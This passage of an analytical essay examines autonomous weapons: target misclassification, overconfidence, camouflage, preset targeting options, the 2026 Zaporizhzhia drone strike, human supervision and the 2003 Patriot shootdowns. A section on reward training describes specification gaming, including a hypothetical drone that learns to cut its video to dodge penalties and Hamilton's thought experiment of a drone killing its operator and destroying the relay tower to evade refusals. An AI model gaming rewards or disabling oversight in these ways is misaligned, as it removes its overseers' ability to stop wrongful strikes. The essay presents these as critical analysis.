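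Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform the Pentagon already uses, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and Maven may well have improved since.

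An army that tests several detectors and buys the best one may still choose the wrong one for its next war if conditions there differ from those in the test. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, found that the ranking of detectors changed in unfamiliar conditions and that larger models were not consistently better.

### High scores for wrong answers

Distribution shift can lower a system's accuracy without lowering its confidence scores, so a weapon with a fixed confidence threshold may still fire. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, describes an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. Its developers had used a sensor that viewed the scene from a slant and searched for only one surface-to-surface missile. When they switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles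 from almost directly above, the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the test, blamed the training data.

If a system's reported confidence is higher than its accuracy, a commander who relies on it when planning attacks will expect too few errors. Suppose a system reports 95 per cent confidence for every target it attacks but is right only 70 per cent of the time. In 100 attacks, the commander would expect 5 wrong targets, when there would be about 30.

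The Air Force result comes from one test of one old program. More recent work suggests that the problem is common but not universal. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that confidence scores often stop matching accuracy when conditions differ from those in the training data, and that they can become too low as well as too high. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), methods that correct the scores using the old data overestimate accuracy in the new conditions. But *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a study of detectors for self-driving cars, found that the popular YOLO family stayed well calibrated in bad weather, while other kinds of detector did worse. The average gap between YOLO's scores and its accuracy never exceeded 3 percentage points.

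That is good evidence that developers can avoid overconfidence in some conditions. But an average gap can hide a larger one among the highest scores, and a weapon attacks only on those. Engineers can also anticipate bad weather, whereas the Air Force program failed on a camera angle that its training data lacked.

Supporters of autonomous weapons could also point out that a fall in accuracy doesn't have to mean more wrong strikes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews earlier tests and concludes that shift hurts detectors mainly by making them miss objects. If a munition fails to detect a launcher, it flies on and nobody dies by mistake. The TNO scores mix misses with false alarms, so this is a fair objection to using them to measure danger to civilians. But the objection assumes that the weapon only looks for targets. If it also has to notice farm workers standing next to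 the launcher, missing them means it attacks when it shouldn't.

A second program could check for unfamiliar pictures and make the weapon hold fire when it finds them. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* tests monitors of this general kind for both what they detect and how long they take. The delay matters a lot for a munition whose dive lasts only twelve seconds.

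### An enemy who changes how things look

Unlike the weather, an enemy can work out which features the classifier relies on and alter them on purpose. He can disguise a launcher or make something harmless look like one. Humanitarian law allows camouflage and decoys, but it forbids false claims to protection, such as putting a red cross on an ammunition lorry.

The best-known case is a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. For six days, a squad of US Marines walked around in front of a system for detecting people so that its developers could train it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected, and it missed all of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one held a stripped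 fir tree in front of him.

Any sentry would have noticed Marines giggling inside a box, but the developers had trained the system on people walking, and the Marines no longer looked like that. Scharre said that the test didn't show what AI could do by 2023, so it is weak evidence about current detectors. It does show how easily people can defeat a detector once they know roughly how it was trained.

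Ordinary camouflage still works against newer systems. Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). Its mean average precision was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most. When the team used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss.

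The pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was plainly visible, so the detector had more trouble telling types apart than finding the vehicle. The types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, and an army that uses Leopards could attack its own tanks if its system mistook them for T-90s.

Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. He thinks it works in large offensives where targets aren't camouflaged. His company and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter leave the final strike decision to an operator.

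Hidden targets mostly cause misses, but an army will want to fix the misses, and doing so can endanger civilians. If the enemy disguises launchers as timber lorries, developers can retrain the classifier to flag vehicles that look more like timber lorries. Suppose this restores the 95 per cent detection rate but raises the false alarm rate from 3 to 12 per cent. In the city with 20 military vehicles among 1,000, the share of correct alarms would fall from 39 to 14 per cent. Decoys can endanger civilians more directly. An attacker who strikes a dummy launcher wastes a munition, and if the dummy is in a village, the strike may also kill people who live there.

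### What a thing is and whether an army may attack it

A classifier can identify an object perfectly without establishing whether an army may lawfully attack it, as with the bus that had gone back to carrying civilians. This is even harder to establish for people.

Even a classifier that recognises rifles perfectly could lead a weapon using the "armed person" profile from the earlier example to attack the wrong people. If seven enemy fighters and three farmers guarding their animals are carrying rifles in a village, the weapon will correctly find ten people with rifles, but the three farmers are not lawful targets. More training pictures of rifles won't help, because whether a farmer has lost his protection depends on what he is doing and why. The profile would also miss enemy fighters who hide their weapons, as some do.

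Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected, as long as they stop fighting and don't try to escape. In a thermal image, a wounded man on the ground and a sniper lying in wait may look like the same long, warm shape. A white cloth may not show up if it is as warm as the air around it.

Developers could train a classifier to recognise raised hands, and it would probably save some lives. But people surrender in many ways. They drop their rifles, wave shirts or walk slowly towards a drone, and developers have far fewer pictures of this than of tanks. If the classifier recognised nine surrenders in ten, the weapon would still attack one surrendering soldier in ten. An enemy who learned which gesture stopped the attack could also use it without surrendering.

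Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a system may correctly identify enemy combatants and still miss reasons not to attack them. They give the example of a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the system only advises, someone can look at the video and see that the person is unarmed, but perhaps nobody looks if the system controls a weapon. They think a commander should normally avoid software whose workings nobody can see, but may delegate narrow tasks to it, such as intercepting missiles, when the alternative is to be overwhelmed.

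Supporters of these systems can fairly object that people misidentify targets too. A drone pilot looking at the same blurred thermal image may be no better than the system at telling a wounded man from a sniper. But the pilot may know that a unit offered to surrender by radio an hour ago, or may be able to circle and wait. So the comparison depends heavily on what else the person knows and how much time he has.

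Buildings can change status too. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence. No autonomous weapon seems to have been involved, and former officials blamed people for the error. But a classifier trained on labels from the same outdated intelligence would have made the same error.

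### Radars, ships and tanks in open ground

Supporters reply that these objections focus on the hardest targets, and that armies have long used weapons that select easier ones. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, cite the radar-seeking Harpy, the Brimstone anti-tank missile and an American missile that can pick out particular ships in a group. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that weapons against equipment can often rely on very distinctive markers of one type of platform, and that some of their targets, such as incoming missiles, have nobody on board. Phil Root of DARPA, describing the test with the Marines, said that "a tank looks like a tank, even when it's moving," whereas a person looks different walking, standing or carrying a weapon.

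If a military radar transmits a signal that almost no civilian equipment transmits, the false alarm rate might be 0.01 per cent instead of 3 per cent. Even if only 20 of 1,000 objects were targets, more than 99 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Legal status is also simpler, because radars, warships and tanks are military objectives by nature.

The reply holds best for radars, because a radar must emit the signal that reveals it in order to work. Its crew can switch it off, but then it is of little use to them. Warships are large and hard to disguise, but the problem of numbers returns in busy shipping lanes, where there are many civilian ships.

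Tanks are harder to identify as lawful targets than they appear. They are easy to recognise in open ground, so their crews try not to stay there. Under branches or in a village, they look more like the pictures that caused TNO's detector trouble. Two armies may also use the same model. A classifier can recognise a T-72 without identifying who is inside or detecting that the crew is climbing out with raised hands.

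A large training set doesn't show that a system can recognise a lawful target either. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that at cinema speed this would be less than ten hours of footage, and question whether that is enough. Developers may have chosen the frames carefully, so the running time alone is a poor measure of the training set. The frames need to differ from one another, and consecutive video frames hardly do. Eker and colleagues kept only every tenth frame of one collection for that reason.

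The invented munition lies between the easy cases and the hard ones. A rocket launcher is military by nature, so its status is rarely in doubt, but it is also a truck, and its crew can make it look like many other trucks. In a box that contains little except military vehicles, a classifier trained on pictures from that front might well be good enough, although it is unclear how many tests it would take to show this. On ordinary farmland at harvest time, the same classifier would have to distinguish each launcher from dozens of other trucks. If the staff changed the profile from "rocket launcher" to "armed person", the successes with radars and ships would be no evidence that the munition could identify people it may lawfully attack.

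## Do the preset options carry what the commander meant?

Even a munition that recognised every launcher correctly could attack when its commander would have wanted it to hold fire. The commander wants fewer rockets to land on his side, without killing farmers or hitting his own troops, but the weapon has only a menu of target types, a pass mark and four lines of conditions. Soldiers get incomplete orders too, so armies tell them the purpose of an operation and expect them to work out the rest. A soldier ordered to destroy rocket launchers wouldn't fire at one that his own side had captured that morning, but the munition would unless somebody had allowed for captured launchers before it took off.

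Preset options can fail to express the commander's intent in four ways. The option the situation requires may be missing, or a category may be too broad. The weapon may follow a rule in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. Or people may have assigned the wrong weights to the possible outcomes.

### No way to hold fire and ask

Suppose that at minute twenty-four the invented munition finds a launcher moving slowly along a road behind a tracked vehicle. The score is 0.96, and the object is an enemy launcher. But the tracked vehicle belongs to the army that launched the munition, whose engineers are towing the launcher away. A drone pilot who saw this would probably call headquarters. The munition has a working radio, but nobody gave it the option of sending a picture and waiting for an answer. The score is above the mark and the launcher is outside the circles, so the munition dives at it.

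Bondar told GZERO Media about cases in Ukraine in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, and the people who saw the mistake concluded that they couldn't delegate such decisions to a machine. For that reason, she describes the human in the loop as a safety measure as well as an ethical one. That software made a recognition error and the munition on the road does not, but a person who sees the picture could prevent the attack in either case.

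If designers add an option to ask permission, they also have to decide what the weapon does when no answer comes within, say, thirty seconds. If it goes back to searching, some launchers will escape whenever the enemy jams its radio. If it attacks, jamming will cause it to attack without permission.

### Categories that take in too much

Developers can train software to recognise categories such as "military truck", according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Many armies build their ambulances on the same chassis as their supply trucks. An army ambulance is a military truck, so the software would be correct to label it as one, but humanitarian law protects the ambulance. To keep the weapon from attacking ambulances, developers would have to add a separate class for them, and a programmer would have to add a line that forbids attacking that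 class.

According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays a *New Scientist* report, the swarm of ten quadcopters near Bakhmut flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. This target category was the broadest possible, so any medic, surrendering soldier or civilian they encountered would have fallen within it.

The people who launched the swarm may have been sure that only Russian soldiers were in the area. If so, they were relying on the location, instead of a target profile, to limit whom the drones attacked. That can be reasonable for a few minutes over a trench line. But it doesn't protect anyone who enters the area after launch, and the drones had no other limit on whom they could attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes what seems to be the same test, but treats it as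 unconfirmed. It places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

Staff can also make a category too narrow. If they select one model of launcher and the enemy has switched to another, the munition will fly past the new model. This error leaves enemy launchers intact rather than killing bystanders, but commanders notice missed launchers quickly, and the obvious remedy is to broaden the category.

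### A rule obeyed at the wrong moment

The staff in the invented example drew a 300-metre circle around the clinic to keep its patients safe. Suppose the programmer wrote the check to run only once, at the start of the dive. A launcher driving towards the clinic at 36 kilometres an hour, or ten metres a second, is 350 metres away when the check runs, so the program allows the attack. The launcher covers 120 metres during the twelve-second dive, and the warhead explodes 230 metres from the clinic, inside the circle, even though the program ran as written.

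A programmer can fix this by repeating the check during the dive, although the munition can't abort below 150 metres. Predicting where the launcher will be at impact and checking that position would be better. Either check would still allow a strike on a launcher parked 310 metres from the clinic. If that launcher is loaded and the strike ignites its rockets, some may fly into the building. The staff chose the 300-metre radius with their own warhead in mind and didn't account for what the target might be carrying.

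Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly say that these mistakes are the easiest to fix, because people wrote the options and other people can read them. A staff could rehearse the attack on a map and ask what the munition would do about an ambulance, a moving launcher or a captured one. That would catch many of them, but the rule about the circle looks sound on paper, and a reviewer would find its fault only by thinking of a launcher that moves.

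### How bad is a wrong strike?

Weights on outcomes are harder to review, because they may not appear anywhere as weights. The munition's pass mark is an example. If *G* is the gain from a correct attack, *L* the loss from a wrongful one and *p* the probability that the target is lawful, the earlier formula favours attacking when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 20, the threshold is 20/30, so the machine attacks when a target is more than 67 per cent likely to be lawful. With *L* = 200, the threshold rises to 200/210, or 95 per cent. Two munitions with the same camera, classifier and target menu would therefore act differently on a hundred targets that are each 80 per cent likely to be lawful. The one with *L* = 20 would attack them all, about twenty of them wrongly. The one with *L* = 200 would attack none, though it could lawfully have destroyed about eighty.

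No experiment can measure *L*. Somebody has to decide how many destroyed launchers would justify one dead family, and most people would rather not write that number down. But any pass mark *t* sets the ratio *L*/*G* at *t*/(1 − *t*), even if nobody states it. If an engineer sets *t* at 0.50 because the classifier makes the fewest errors there, the engineer has treated a wrongful strike as exactly as bad as a correct one is good. A contract can also influence the ratio without anyone discussing civilians. If it requires the munition to attack 90 per cent of the launchers in a trial, the engineers may lower the pass mark until it does.

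Training can change the ratio while the pass mark stays the same. Launchers are rare in most footage, so developers often make a missed launcher count for more in the training penalty. Suppose it counts five times as much, and the scores would otherwise have been true probabilities. The odds implied by each score are then five times too high, and a picture with only a 64 per cent chance of showing a launcher scores 0.90. The commander still sees a pass mark of 0.90, but the ratio behind it has dropped from 9 to 1.8.

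Counting "hold fire" as zero is also a choice, because a launcher that isn't attacked may go on to shell a town. If the harm from that shelling is *M*, the threshold falls to *L*/(*L* + *G* + *M*). With *L* = 200, *G* = 10 and *M* = 30, it falls from 95 per cent to 83. This is a legitimate reason to attack on weaker evidence, but only if the launcher is about to fire, which the munition can't detect.

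A single *L* also treats all mistakes as equal. *L* might be 20 for destroying an empty lorry and 2,000 for destroying a full bus. With *G* = 10, the threshold would be 67 per cent if the object could only be a launcher or an empty lorry, and 99.5 per cent if it could only be a launcher or a full bus. To use both values of *L*, the software would have to estimate how likely the object is to be a lorry or a bus, which a classifier with only the labels "launcher" and "not launcher" doesn't do.

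The same arithmetic gives the value of being able to ask a person. Suppose that the delay from asking reduces the value of the result by 1, and that the person always answers correctly, which is a generous assumption. For a target with an 80 per cent chance of being lawful, and with *G* = 10 and *L* = 20, attacking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, holding fire is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Asking is better than attacking until the probability reaches 95 per cent. A munition that can't ask will attack anything above 67 per cent. Under its weights, that is the better of the two options it has, so the fault lies in leaving out the option to ask.

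### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and one of them killed three people. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team told Kramer of *The New York Times* that artificial intelligence had guided that drone without a pilot.

According to investigators, people made most of the choices. Operators launched the drones towards a particular gas station, 14 kilometres from the front line according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Someone had loaded pictures of the terrain so that the drones could follow landmarks. Developers had trained the software to recognise and attack certain types of object, and investigators said they found those types, such as propane tanks, in the code. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator,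 so after launch nobody could approve the attack, redirect it or call it off.

The onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, had to choose the exact object to hit at the gas station, most likely the propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the station, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student who had tried to run, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, later died of their injuries. Officials first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India.

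The machine's known failure was in how it flew. A drone following fixed coordinates or one flown by a pilot could have hit the same wall, though a pilot might have seen the building in time. The operators intended an explosion at a gas station in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been trying out its autonomous drones on civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, and also on military recruitment centres. It isn't clear why. A gas station can become a military objective if it supplies an army, but the officials described the fuel pumps and propane tanks as civilian.

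On the reported facts, the attack on the gas station was deliberate, and a navigation failure determined who died. If the drone had cleared the building and hit a full tank, more people might have died, and the preset options would have done what their makers meant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, where a system may work exactly as designed and the harm comes from human intent, from misalignment, where a system pursues something that people didn't intend. Correcting the navigation failure would make the drone more likely to reach the gas station. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the *Times* that the Russians were looking for errors and would correct them, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*.

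Some experts cited by Kramer think that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons, because software can make a decision just before impact and an artillery shell can't. That could save lives, but only if someone gives the weapon conditions for calling off a strike. The class "propane tank" describes a container, but not the people standing next to it. Ukraine has tested its own autonomous system in occupied Crimea against fuel storage and military equipment, and its former defence minister said no civilians died. A class such as "fuel tank" would fit both an army's depot and a roadside gas station.

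It is debatable whether the expert group's description of an autonomous weapon covers the Zaporizhzhia drone. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets from a category. If the planners knew which tanks stood at the gas station and were content to hit any of them, they could claim to have chosen a specific group. If they only told the drone to look for tanks on arrival, they chose a category. Hindustan Times describes the second case, reporting that the operators designated no target.

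Nearly all of this account comes from what Ukrainian investigators, whose country is at war with Russia, told and showed the *Times*. Reporters saw debris from two other drones and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the *Times* article. Officials did say that this drone's module was unencrypted and that they had examined what was on it.

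The physical evidence suggests that the drone picked its own target but doesn't prove it. Rzeczpospolita notes that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. A small computer could be there only for navigation. The claim therefore depends mainly on the code, which readers know only from the officials' description. A Ukrainian defence adviser had described a similar drone before the details of the strike came out. According to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, it carried a camera and a different onboard computer, flew between preset waypoints, and then searched for a target by itself. This makes the account more plausible, though it also comes from the Ukrainian side. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians,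 but Rzeczpospolita says this holds only if the findings are right. They probably are, but outside specialists would have to examine the code to confirm them.

### Points for the wrong thing

Software trained by reward can also fail by satisfying its instructions in a way nobody foresaw. The program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives points for the results. Over a very large number of attempts, training makes the choices that led to more points more likely. The points are supposed to stand for what the developers want, but if the program can earn them some other way, training will favour that too. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming, in which a system technically satisfies its instructions but violates the intentions behind them.

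Suppose developers train a drone with the weights used earlier, 10 points for each launcher destroyed and a deduction of 20 for each wrongful strike. The simulator counts the launchers automatically, but it deducts points for a wrongful strike only if a simulated reviewer sees the strike on the drone's video. A drone that is right 80 per cent of the time and films every impact averages 4 points per attack. If the video always cuts out just before impact, the drone destroys the same objects but averages 8. Early in training the video sometimes cuts out by chance. Those attempts score higher on average, so training makes the drone cut the video more often, even if the program has no concept of hiding anything.

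The developers could deduct 20 points whenever the video is lost. But the drone would then lose points every time the enemy jammed it, so it might learn to avoid areas with jammers, which is where the enemy keeps its launchers.

Real programs have done this in harmless settings. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress towards the finish. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept crashing and catching fire, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

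The best-known military example is hypothetical. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles but needed an operator's approval to attack. When the operator refused, the drone killed him. After the developers trained it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the refusals. News sites reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such a simulation and wouldn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

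The thought experiment resembles the problem with the video, because penalising one unwanted method makes the next one more attractive. It can't show how likely any of this is, and it depends on an odd scoring rule that rewarded the imaginary drone for destroying missiles even after the operator had refused. If only approved strikes earned points, killing the operator would gain it nothing. Developers can easily make that correction once they have noticed the problem, which in CoastRunners they did by watching a boat go round in circles. OpenAI reported in 2026 that more capable systems, AI agents under test, had also acted outside their authorised scope.

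### Which weapons this evidence concerns

A drone's image classifier, however, pursues no goal of this kind. It scores each picture separately. Developers trained it on labelled pictures, so its output never affected which picture came next during training, and it could not learn that cutting a video or destroying a tower would improve its results. A hand-written rule, such as the one in the ship's gun, doesn't learn at all.

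This objection is right about most of the weapons discussed so far. A classifier can exploit its training penalty in a limited sense, for example by scoring the trees behind the launchers instead of the launchers, but this produces a recognition error that leads to no sequence of actions. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the Zaporizhzhia drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Tracking specific objects is ordinary recognition. Although developers also often train systems by reward in virtual settings, nothing in the reports suggests that this drone had learned to exploit a score. Hamilton's story and the boat race are therefore poor arguments against the drone. The missing options, broad categories and badly chosen weights are better arguments, since they can cause harm even in a weapon with no goals.

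The evidence on reward is relevant to weapons that learn how to manoeuvre, or how to divide targets among a swarm, by collecting points. Armed forces have experimented with these. In August 2020 a program that Heron Systems had trained by reward beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA. It favoured head-on gun attacks, which American pilots don't practise against each other because they might collide. Those attacks might be good tactics in a war, or the program might have favoured them because a crash in a simulator only loses points. The 5–0 result fits either explanation.

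The evidence is also relevant to any future weapon built around an agent that receives a general order and makes its own plan. The 2026 tests are closest to that case, although their agents worked on computers and had no weapons. Language models that choose from menus of actions in war games fall between such agents and systems with preset options, and they matter mostly for the risk of escalation.

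Engineers can put a reward-trained pilot inside hand-written limits, enforced by separate software that the pilot can't alter. This sensible precaution would keep the drone in its box however many points it could score outside. But training would still favour whatever scored best within the limits. If the pilot earned points for every launcher and the limits barred attacks within 300 metres of a clinic, it could learn to attack a launcher 301 metres from the clinic, because that would score the same as attacking one three kilometres away.

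## Can a human supervisor stop a wrong attack?

The earlier estimate of what it is worth to ask a person assumed that the person always answers correctly. Real supervisors don't, and some never get the chance to answer. Take the captured launcher at minute twenty-four, which the army's own engineers are towing away. Suppose the munition now announces each attack, and a sergeant at a screen can press a button to stop it. To save the engineers, she needs:

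1. time to look and decide before the munition drops below 150 metres, after which nobody can abort the dive;
2. information from somewhere other than the munition, such as a radio report of the capture, because the munition's picture and its score of 0.96 both point to an enemy launcher;
3. a way to intervene, which means a working button and a working radio link;
4. the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper, because a sergeant whose superiors punish her for every launcher that escapes will seldom press the button on a hunch.

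If any one of these four is missing, the attack goes ahead. If each is in place 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four are in place about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). About a third of wrong attacks would then go ahead even if the sergeant never made a mistake.

### Eighty minutes of checking in every hour

Suppose a supervisor oversees ten armed drones over a city. Each drone raises 12 alarms an hour, and a proper check takes 40 seconds, so checking all 120 alarms would take 80 minutes of work every hour. Even if she never looks away from the screen, she can check only 90, so at least 30 go unchecked.

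If the drones need her approval, they don't attack on those 30 alarms, and some targets escape. If she can only veto attacks, they attack on all 30. In the earlier example of a city where 20 of 1,000 vehicles were military, 61 per cent of the alarms were false. At that rate the drones would strike about 18 civilian vehicles an hour without anyone having looked at them.

Giving the sergeant fewer drones helps less than the total checking time suggests. Seven drones raise 84 alarms an hour, which take 56 minutes to check, but alarms don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before she can start on one is *ρs*/(2(1 − *ρ*)), where *s* is the length of a check and *ρ* is the share of her time that checks take up. With seven drones, *ρ* is 0.93 and the average wait is 280 seconds, long enough for a launcher to drive away. With five drones, the wait falls to 40 seconds.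 A commander who wants seven drones per sergeant will be tempted to let the drones attack if the sergeant hasn't answered within a minute.

She could also get through all 120 alarms in the hour by spending only 30 seconds on each. But she would probably have used the ten seconds she saves on each check to compare the picture with something else, and that comparison may be most of what makes her useful. The classifier in the city wrongly flags about 29 civilian vehicles. If she has a separate source, she might wrongly approve attacks on one in ten of them, or about three. If she has only the same blurred thermal image that misled the classifier, she might approve seven in ten, or about 21. Both rates are invented, but people and classifiers do tend to struggle with the same pictures when those contain too little detail.

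### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. CNAS (2017) describes Patriot, a ground-based system, as highly automated. Its computers track and classify objects in the sky, and operators see the conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March local time. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, as it began its descent. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. They saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight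 at them, and the battery received no reply to its identification query. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

A minute is more time than many decisions in missile defence allow. The inquiry board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed the Tornado was a missile aimed at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

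The battery's crew also had almost nothing to check the symbol against. The Tornado's transponder, the device that answers identification queries, had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

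People had also made the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile too broad. They based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The board thought they should have based the criteria on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew could have held fire, but the army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. An operator can disbelieve a computer under pressure, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when a warning system falsely reported American missiles. But this crew would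 have had to defy their training within a minute, with no evidence that the symbol was wrong.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that in the two cases the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary does not describe what the battery's crew saw on the screen before firing at the F/A-18 or how much time they had.

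The summary does explain why such errors were likely. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,500 friendly sorties for every missile. Two wrong attacks in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which fits two wrong attacks out of eleven. As with the vehicles in the city, real targets were so rare that even a very low false alarm rate made a large share of the attacks wrong.

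The board thought that largely automatic operation by crews who trusted the software suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require skills that many operators had lost. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied".

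Supporters of automation can point to the other nine engagements. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews also had reason to fear missing a missile. In 1991 a software fault stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, from tracking a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. A supervisor can't easily correct this kind of failure, because no alarm appears on the screen.

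### When the machine is right and the people are wrong

In Arkin's example of the USS *Vincennes*, the crew shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading data that were largely right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call this a case of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgement. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

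The Patriot crew should have trusted their system less, and the *Vincennes* crew should have trusted theirs more. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical would therefore have helped one crew and not the other. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a supervisor corrects a share *c* of its errors but also overturns a share *a* of its correct answers. The share of wrong answers that remains is

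*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*a*.

A supervisor who catches 80 per cent of a machine's mistakes can still increase the total number of errors if she also overturns correct answers. If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a supervisor who overturns 3 per cent of its correct answers reduces the error rate to 3.9 per cent, but one who overturns 5 per cent of them increases it to 5.8 per cent. The more accurate the machine is, the fewer correct answers she can overturn before she adds more errors than she removes.

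The two kinds of mistake needn't do equal harm, though. A sergeant who can only veto attacks may wrongly spare a launcher, but she can't order an attack that the machine has advised against, as the *Vincennes* crew did. Limiting her to a veto therefore protects civilians from her errors as well as the machine's. A wrong veto does more harm in missile defence, where it may let the missile hit the ship.

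### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they have reason to doubt it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it in 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

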